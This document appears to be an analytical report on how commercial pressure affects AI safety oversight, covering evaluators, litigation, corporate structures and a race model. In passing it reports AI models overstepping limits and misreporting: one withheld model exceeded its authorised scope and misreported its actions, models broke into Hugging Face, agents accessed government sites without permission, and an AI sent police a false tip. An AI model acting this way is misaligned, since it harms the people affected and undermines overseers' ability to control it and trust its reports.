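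METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public version of the Risk Report made Anthropic seem more certain than it was.

Anthropic said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding it from these competitors protects Anthropic's business, but it could also be a sincere safety measure, since Amodei has warned about how fast the industry is moving. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more without seeing the evidence, but METR has the right to describe the redactions, so it can at least tell them that something important is missing.

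### A promise made at the White House

On 29 September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and "morally binding". It leaves the audits to the companies' boards, so a company can choose an evaluator, agree on the scope and decide what to do about the results.

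A board might take a bad audit seriously, and some are better placed to do so than others. The trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and the foundation appoints all of OpenAI's. At an ordinary company, the directors answer only to stockholders. The accord sets the same expectations for all these boards, and nobody outside a company can enforce them.

The government has kept some pressure on the companies. The day after the signing, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson revealed that the agency had opened an investigation weeks earlier into possible harms to consumers, covering several of the signatories. The FTC can demand confidential documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices.

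How it will use them is uncertain. Austin (2026) notes in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that President Trump had threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development. He then appointed Ferguson to the task force that manages the government's relations with them. An agency under that kind of direction might punish a company for misleading customers but seems unlikely to punish one for releasing a model too soon.

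The administration has been firmer about accidents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. The White House responded that it was "not optional" for companies to report security incidents and repair the harm (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). The government can learn what went wrong from such reports, but only afterwards.

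OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also creating an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for the US stockbrokers that fund it. But a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. Austin points out that nobody supervises the new body in a similar way, so the companies that pay for it could weaken a rule that became expensive.

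### Asking the public

The public has less influence than evaluators. A poll that Austin cites found that 86% of Americans would support independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, but no one is required to act on that result.

Companies sometimes run their own consultations. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the results. When it released Claude 3 the following year, it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the model's rules. The participants influenced a commercial product, but Anthropic decided which of their ideas to use.

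Public consultation poses little risk to a company's income because the company can reject any proposal that would reduce it. Companies also tend to consult the public about how a model should behave, not about whether to delay it or charge less for it. A company could promise in advance to adopt the result or publish its reasons for refusing, which would make ignoring the public more embarrassing without giving the public a veto.

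### Who could force a company to act

The main outsiders differ a great deal in what they can learn and what they can do:

| Outsider | What they can learn | What they can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators | Unpublished evidence, within the agreed scope | Publish findings, with redactions |
| People in a consultation | What the company chooses to tell them | Make recommendations |
| Stockholders of a listed company | Public filings, and some board records on request | Sue the directors or the company |
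| State attorneys general | Documents they can demand in an investigation | Sue, with the most authority over charities |
| Campaign groups | Public information, unless a court orders the company to release more | Ask a court for an order in some cases |

The European Commission comes closest to combining inspection and enforcement, at least in law. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it in Europe. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers cover only the EU market, so the Commission couldn't prevent a company from training the model or selling it elsewhere.

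### Suing over the balance

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), so Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law decides who can sue over how their directors balance profit against other interests. Plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The current text covers every type of lawsuit to enforce the balancing duty, so plaintiffs can't avoid the threshold by framing the claim differently.

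For a very valuable company, listing makes an enormous difference. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. While it was private, the plaintiffs would have needed:

0.02 × $965 billion = $19.3 billion

At the same value after listing, they would need only $2 million, 9,650 times less. A small pension fund or a wealthy individual could then sue, whereas before listing only a giant investor such as Amazon or Google, or a large coalition, could have done so. OpenAI is still private, and at its spring valuation of $852 billion the threshold would be about $17 billion.

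Winning remains hard, because Delaware's courts defer to directors who were informed and disinterested. Suppose Anthropic's directors released a model despite a warning from METR, and the minutes showed they had discussed the warning and concluded that the revenue would pay for better safety research. A judge might have to uphold the decision even if they thought it was a bad one.

The plaintiffs face other obstacles too. They would usually be suing on the company's behalf, so they would first have to show that the board couldn't judge the claim fairly. They must generally have owned shares at the time of the decision, so people who bought in November 2026 can't challenge an October decision. The law also lets a company's charter protect directors from paying damages in most cases of this kind. A successful plaintiff might still get a court order, but a lawyer hoping for a share of a large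 payment has little reason to take the case.

Stockholders may do better by claiming that directors failed to monitor risk, which doesn't depend on how they struck the balance. Delaware directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks that matter most to the business. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors of an AI company who never asked about dangerous models could face the same claim, and the 2% threshold would not apply. But the test is whether the board made an effort, so directors who receive regular safety reports are hard to sue even if their decisions turn out badly.

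### What a listing makes public

A listed company must publish audited accounts every year, shorter reports every quarter, and prompt notice of certain major events. Investors who lose money because the company misled them about something important can sue under federal law, even if they own less than $2 million of stock. Anthropic therefore has to be more careful about what it tells the market than when it was private.

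These rules protect people who buy shares, so they cover only what a reasonable investor would consider important. A serious fault in Claude would probably qualify if it threatened sales, but might not if it harmed strangers and cost Anthropic nothing. Stockholders with a proper purpose can also ask for certain board records, though Delaware narrowed the range in 2025.

Disclosing a risk can protect a company from lawsuits without making its products safer. Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that AI may pose existential risks to humanity. An investor who bought shares after reading this would struggle to claim later that the company had hidden the danger.

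### Attorneys general and charity law

Attorneys general can't use Section 367 because they own no shares, but they can enforce charity law. OpenAI began as a charity and a charity still controls it, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware could negotiate conditions on its restructuring and can go to court if OpenAI breaks them. Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, so attorneys general have no comparable authority over it and must rely on laws that apply to businesses in general or to AI developers in particular.

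A California law in effect since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents, and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every 16 minutes. A fine of this size is unlikely to change a decision about a major release, though the publicity from it might.

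### What Musk's lawsuit achieved

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it roughly $38 million, tried as a donor to enforce its charitable purpose. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming they had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit, and he later added Microsoft as a defendant. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case was pending, but offered an early trial.

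The trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026, after OpenAI had completed the restructuring. Musk lost because the jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its promises to the public.

Musk also represented the public imperfectly, because he runs a competing AI business that would have gained from any damage to OpenAI. That doesn't make his claims false, but it shows a weakness of private enforcement. Few people can afford years of litigation against a company like OpenAI, and the few who can include its commercial rivals.

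The case made public the Microsoft contract, the testimony about revenue targets, and Kolter's account of his committee's work. A court can order a company to hand over documents that it would never give to a journalist, and these can become public even if the plaintiff loses. But the documents in this case came out years after most of the decisions they described.

### The suit to stop frontier development

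On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Opponents can thus use a company's warnings as evidence even when those warnings protect it against its investors.

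California's unfair competition law suits the non-profits because it lets courts order a business to stop a harmful practice. But private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, and a possible future extinction has not yet caused anyone such a loss. The state's Supreme Court made this requirement easier for organisations to meet in 2023, when it let a medical association sue an insurer because the association had spent staff time countering the insurer's policy. The non-profits could try a similar argument about the time they have spent on AI.

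They would then have to persuade a judge that training a powerful model is an unfair business practice and that a state court should halt the work of five companies. Judges are usually reluctant to make decisions that large without clear instructions from a legislature. A narrower order, such as one requiring outside testing before a release, might have a better chance.

The non-profits also need technical evidence, and they have seen much less of it than METR and Apollo have. An evaluator can't freely share confidential material, but any plaintiff can use its published findings, and a lawyer can work out what to ask for from a note that the company redacted important evidence. The findings can also help the company's directors, who can show a Delaware court that they were well informed if they read an evaluator's warning and discussed it before releasing the model anyway.

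## Whether commercial pressure weakens safety oversight

An evaluator's warning changes what a company does only if someone inside is willing to act on it when that costs money. Safety oversight includes the tests a model has to pass, the people who judge the results, and the boards and committees that can refuse a release. Commercial pressure could weaken it in five ways:

- A launch date can leave testers too little time, or make a bad result awkward to report.
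- Competition can make managers afraid that a rival will get ahead while they fix a problem.
- Employees who own shares lose money if a delay lowers the company's value.
- Investors can hold back the next round of funding from a company that moves too slowly.
- A company can rewrite its own safety rules once they become expensive to follow.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition alone could make AI developers less careful. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works as intended and a 30% chance of disaster.

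Suppose that one team has a capability of 1.0 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, while a weaker team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses 0.2. Their scores are:

1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5

0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

The weaker team wins because it was more reckless, and its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

This example shows how the scoring works, but not what sensible teams would choose. In the model, each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given how the others will probably behave. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on what the paper calls enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. At an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

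When two teams have an enmity of 1 and each knows only its own capability, which can range from 0 to 1, each does best by setting its safety at half its capability. The stronger team in the example would still choose 0.5, but the weaker one would choose 0.4 and score 0.4. The stronger team wins, but there is still a 50% chance of disaster because it cut its precautions in case the other team was close behind.

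The paper's formulas give these average chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

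In this model, more rivals and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. The risk is lowest when nobody knows any team's capability, but once each team knows its own, learning about the others leaves the risk unchanged or lowers it. These results therefore don't support Anthropic's decision to redact METR's evidence on how fast Anthropic's research is moving. The model treats each team's capability as fixed, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's stated worry that the evidence could help rivals speed up.

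The model makes the strong assumptions that precautions always slow a team down, that one winner takes everything, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Every team also draws its capability from the same range, feels the same enmity and chooses its safety level once. The model leaves out customers, regulators, boards and smaller accidents that might serve as a warning. Real AI companies sell competing models side by side, and OpenAI had a warning in July 2026 when its models broke into Hugging Face. On the other hand, a team in the model suffers fully from any disaster it causes, while a real company has less reason to be careful if its mistakes mostly hurt strangers.

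The model doesn't include money either. A company might hate losing to a rival because it would lose customers, or because it thinks the rival would be careless. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports Jacob Coxon's view that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. A charity with the same belief might race just as hard, so not all of a race's effects on safety come from the pursuit of revenue.

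### Eight episodes

Commercial interests and safety commitments have come into conflict in public at least eight times since 2024:

| Date | What the company had promised | Who could say no | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | OpenAI would give a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superhuman AI | OpenAI's managers | The research team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team, which reportedly never got the computing |
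| April 2025 | OpenAI would put strong safeguards on models with dangerous capabilities | OpenAI's managers and its board's safety committee | OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic would pause development if a model's abilities outran its safeguards | Anthropic's board | Anthropic dropped the promise |
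| 26–27 February 2026 | Anthropic would not let anyone use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic's leaders | Anthropic refused to lift the ban for the US defence department, and the government told its agencies to stop using Claude |
| April 2026 | Anthropic would match its safeguards to a model's risks | Anthropic's leaders | Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations |
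| 8 September 2026 | Anthropic would put safety before speed when the two conflicted | Managers; a researcher could only object or leave | Coxon resigned and criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which replied immediately |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI's new models would meet its safety standards | The chief executive, or the foundation's safety committee | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra |
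| 3 October 2026 | OpenAI would assess the risks of each major launch | The chief executive, or the foundation's safety committee | David Robinson, who had led its safety reports, announced he had quit; OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its practices |

The company kept its commitment in three of these cases, though this put it at some disadvantage. The table can't show how often each outcome occurs, because outsiders hear only about conflicts that someone makes public.

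### Launch dates

Robinson, a safety leader who quit OpenAI, wrote the safety reports for 12 of its launches in three and a half years. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argued in *The Atlantic* that the company rushes from one launch to the next without taking enough care. He wants AI laboratories to work like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where backup systems catch human errors. He doesn't think new rules would be enough, because he sees the problem as cultural.

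Jan Leike had made a similar complaint in May 2024, when he resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A former colleague, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that, by his estimate, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were left by that August.

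OpenAI has released products quickly. Tech Brew (2026) counted more than 20 model updates in the year to February 2026, along with shopping, an app marketplace and advertisements. Anthropic released five major models in the same period. Frequent launches don't prove that the testing was poor, since many updates are small. But the people who complained were responsible for the testing or for research on the risks, and OpenAI replied to Robinson in general terms without addressing his point about time.

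In July 2026 OpenAI also merged its safety and research teams under one vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Safety staff may have more influence on a model if they work beside the people who train it, but they may find it harder to object if they report to someone whose job is to finish it.

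GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against the claim that commercial pressure weakens safety oversight. At a very inconvenient time, one day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had expected to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex the following month. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

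Several things made this decision easier. OpenAI could go on selling the earlier Astra model. Business customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work. The public was also watching, because AI agents had recently gained unauthorised access to several organisations' systems, including US government websites, according to KFBK News Radio's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). These circumstances don't make the decision insincere, but they do mean that OpenAI has not yet had to choose, at least in public, between addressing a danger customers don't care about and releasing a model it badly needs to sell.

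### Shares and investors

In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave while a sale of their shares was at risk. The threat of losing shares can also discourage criticism. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. One departing employee, Kokotajlo, refused to sign. OpenAI abandoned the practice after journalists revealed it.

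Coxon seems to have at least taken the incentive seriously. He told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also notes that he still had shares in his previous employer, OpenAI, which he criticised just as strongly.

Coxon's testimony about Anthropic is weaker than the headlines suggested. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he predicted that people under pressure to race will eventually "skip steps in the oversight process". He also thought that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped justify pushing ahead.

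Two senior colleagues supported part of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both presumably own shares, so owning shares doesn't keep everyone from speaking up. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Staff who support an industry-wide slowdown may still not want their own company to slow down alone.

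There is less direct evidence that investors have weakened safety checks. OpenAI's revenue targets, which were tied to Microsoft's funding, show that investors can push a company to sell more, but nobody has published a message in which an investor asked a developer to skip a test. Commercial pressure could still weaken checks without such a request. Nolan describes both companies as struggling to balance safety research with building models that win customers while they prepared to sell shares. OpenAI paused some training after the break-in at Hugging Face, but on 28 August it began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra.

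Investors also dislike accidents, which is partly why Anthropic devoted so much of its share presentation to safety. An investor who expects to hold the stock for years may want more testing than a manager who has promised a launch next week.

### Rewriting the rules

Developers write their own safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework that allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

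There is a reasonable argument for letting OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival releases a model without comparable ones. If anyone can already get dangerous help from the rival's model, withholding that help from OpenAI's customers may protect nobody. But OpenAI would itself judge whether the rival's safeguards were comparable, and it would profit from deciding that they weren't. If several companies adopted the same rule, one careless release could lead all of them to relax their safeguards. Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams might reach a dangerous outcome this way, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others.

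OpenAI's older charter, by contrast, contains what the Future of Life Institute (2025) calls an "assist clause", under which OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values and help it instead. In the race model, this would reduce OpenAI's enmity towards that project to zero and remove OpenAI's reason to cut corners on safety. The clause is weakened, again, because OpenAI decides which projects qualify.

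Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The old policy set capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't provide them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the revision the policy's most significant update so far. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the revision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

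The new document defends the change on safety grounds. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, it argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision inside Anthropic, thinks such specific commitments were a mistake from the start. A board member quoted by Semafor wrote that the company had moved away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

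Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. People had joined the company and defended it partly because of these promises. The old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards in some circumstances if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. But a company makes binding commitments because it expects to want to break them later, so a promise that lasts only until competition becomes severe gives no protection from the pressure it was meant to guard against.

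Anthropic now has fewer rules that would make it stop, but in return it lets outsiders see more of what it does. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external reviews of those reports. METR's October reviews examined one of the reports.

An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. *Time* reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it thought it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. In the race model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, so a team that is far ahead can be careful and still win. This may be why a company would accept such a condition. A promise to slow down only when ahead requires caution when it is least likely to lose the company the race, and requires less in a close race, when the model predicts the most danger.

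Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Frequent revision can be reasonable, since the technology changes quickly and a rule from 2023 may no longer make sense. But the company itself decides when a rule is obsolete, and it may do so sooner if the rule is expensive to follow.

### Two contrary cases at Anthropic

Two days after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic refused the US defence department's demand to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The department had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, but Anthropic would not remove its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors, and Anthropic sued.

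The contract was small for Anthropic, at about 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The supply-chain label could have cost it far more, because many of its customers and partners also work for the military. So Anthropic's leaders accepted a serious commercial risk to keep a specific limit. The refusal also brought them good publicity, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store that weekend, but they could hardly have expected that.

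OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours. It said its contract contained similar prohibitions, though critics doubted they were as strict. If the critics are right, the episode supports Anthropic's argument that a company acting alone may lose the business to a rival. The department held that an elected government, not a private supplier, should decide how the military uses lawful tools. Anthropic's refusal protected its safety rule, but it did so by denying control to outsiders.

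Anthropic again limited its own sales in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, so the company offered it only to a few dozen organisations, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. They could use it to repair their systems before attackers obtained similar tools. A general release would have earned more from ordinary customers if Anthropic had enough computing capacity to serve them. But the selected organisations were also valuable customers and partners, so the restriction probably cost Anthropic less than it appeared to.

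The size of the cost may explain these decisions better than the idea that Anthropic always puts profit first. A ban on two military uses affects one kind of customer, and a restricted release delays income from one model. A pause in development could have made Anthropic fall behind across its whole business, just as it was trying to raise tens of billions of dollars.

### The case that revenue improves safety

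Some defenders of commercial AI think revenue strengthens oversight because safety researchers need access to the most advanced models, which only a few rich companies can train. A company without customers would soon have no such model to study and little influence over the industry's standards. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic also argue that more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better, so safety and capability don't inherently conflict. They concede that a powerful model can do more harm when it goes wrong.

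Revenue can fund safety research, but it doesn't guarantee that a company will spend money on it. OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly never received its promised share of computing power, even though the company's sales were growing quickly. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 but still had an operating loss of $1.26 billion, so its safety researchers compete for computing power with products whose sales have to cover the cost of that computing power.

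The argument that customers reward safety is stronger, but it covers only some risks. A bank that uses an AI agent wants it to follow instructions, keep secrets and report its mistakes, and will change supplier if the agent doesn't. Such a customer would notice the weaknesses of GPT-6.1 Astra, which exceeded its authorised scope and misreported its actions. But the bank has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less helpful to terrorists or less likely to escape human control in five years. Competition for customers should therefore improve checks for problems that customers can notice, but may draw staff and time away from other checks.

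The source of revenue also matters. Advertisers pay for people's attention, so a company that depends on advertising may earn more when users talk to a chatbot for longer, whether or not the extra time is good for them. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 as it introduced advertisements, compared its course to Facebook's mistakes. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* describes a wider worry among researchers about products designed for engagement at the expense of consumer protection. People who use a free chatbot have less power to complain than enterprise customers, who can write reliability into their contracts.

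### Comparing corporate structures

If a company's structure can protect its mission from commercial pressure, companies with different structures should behave differently. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, looked for such differences in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry. The report compares the structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with each company's conduct. The comparison is useful because the structures vary: Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation, OpenAI has moved from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation (PBC), and Anthropic combines PBC status with a trust.

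Lévesque finds that all three companies claim to benefit humanity but "ultimately move to the beat of the market". *Coming Soon*, a summary published two weeks earlier, concludes more cautiously that corporate structure alone does not make companies live up to their missions. Lévesque expects stock-market listings to weaken the incentive to put mission above profit, though they also give activist shareholders and securities law more influence.

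The evidence supports a cautious version of the claim that commercial pressure weakens safety oversight. The claim in the report's introduction that the companies resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest" is too strong. Anthropic gave up some income when it refused the defence department's terms, as did OpenAI when it decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. A defender of these governance structures could also reply that no one expects a structure to work alone. The foundation's safety committee, which an ordinary company would not have, has formally asked OpenAI for delays.

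DeepMind's history shows what can happen when founders seek protection too late. Google bought the British laboratory in 2014, and DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly because they did not want a single company to control very powerful AI. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended the talks. Google already owned DeepMind and supplied the money and computing it relied on, so the founders had little to bargain with except the threat to leave. In Hart's terms, they had sold the residual right of control and were asking for part of it back. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote special rights for a nonprofit or a trust into their structures before they became highly valuable.

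Elon Musk's company xAI shows that PBC status does little without a second party to defend it. Musk founded xAI in Nevada as a PBC in 2023, and CNBC later found that it had dropped the status by May 2024. No foundation, trust or attorney general had a right to block the change. It attracted so little attention that one of Musk's lawyers still described xAI as a PBC in a court filing a year later. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. SpaceX, another Musk company, absorbed xAI in 2026.

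CNN (2026) describes a global backlash against xAI after its chatbot, Grok, generated sexual images of people without their consent for weeks before the company intervened. It would be wrong to blame xAI's later problems on its legal form, since Alphabet has never been a public benefit corporation and its leaders have generally been more cautious than Musk. A company's leaders, reputation and existing business probably matter at least as much as its legal form.

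The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* suggests that the people and companies around a private AI developer may threaten its mission more than ordinary shareholders do, so even strong protection against shareholders may not be enough. OpenAI's board faced this pressure in November 2023, when most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board fired Sam Altman. No shareholder can outvote Anthropic's founders, but they still need engineers, computing power and customers.

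The alternative is to let investors overrule the people who protect a mission. According to a paper summarised by Governance Intelligence, such an override reduces the danger that insulated directors will do great harm to investors, but also makes those directors less effective at pursuing safety.

### How strong is the evidence that revenue is the cause?

Anthropic provides the most direct evidence, because it named competition as a reason for revising its policy. But competition can matter for reasons other than revenue. If Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe that a careless rival would be dangerous, they might have made the same change even with unlimited donations. They also cited weak regulation, and they had learned since 2023 how hard it is to define a dangerous capability in advance. Each of these factors could have contributed, and outsiders cannot measure how much.

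Comparing companies doesn't solve the problem, because there are so few of them. Lévesque examined three, and xAI makes a fourth, but the four differ in age, size, leadership and products as well as in structure. Even Yue and Nagle, who had thousands of contributors to study, found it difficult to separate the effect of the PyTorch donation from other events that autumn.

Founders also chose their companies' governance structures. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted to put more weight on safety, and then built a trust to protect that aim. If Anthropic behaves more cautiously than xAI, the trust may be part of the reason, or the founders' convictions may have produced both the trust and the caution. A fair test would require assigning trusts to some founders at random, which is impossible.

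Most of the relevant decisions happen in private. Companies have good reason to announce that they withheld a dangerous model, and researchers who resign have good reason to explain why, but nobody announces a routine decision such as ending a test three days early when nothing important was missed. Even when a dispute becomes public, people disagree about its cause. CNN, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, after she opposed a plan to allow pornographic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI's stated reason was that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she called "absolutely false". An outsider can't tell from this whether her objections played any part.

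Commercial pressure on AI companies doesn't prove that another kind of developer would have been more careful, so critics also need to explain what they are comparing the companies with. Governments have taken great risks in military races without seeking profit, and a university laboratory may have less money for security than OpenAI does.

Better evidence would come from records of decisions that did not become scandals. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee could publish how many delays it has requested, how long they lasted, and how much income each model was expected to bring in. If the committee asked for long delays to minor products but only short ones to major products with similar risks, that would suggest commercial pressure. Researchers could also use Anthropic's listing, comparing its testing times and safety reports before and after November 2026 with those of OpenAI, which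 is still private. A comparison of only two companies would be suggestive at best, and OpenAI may go public before there is much to compare.
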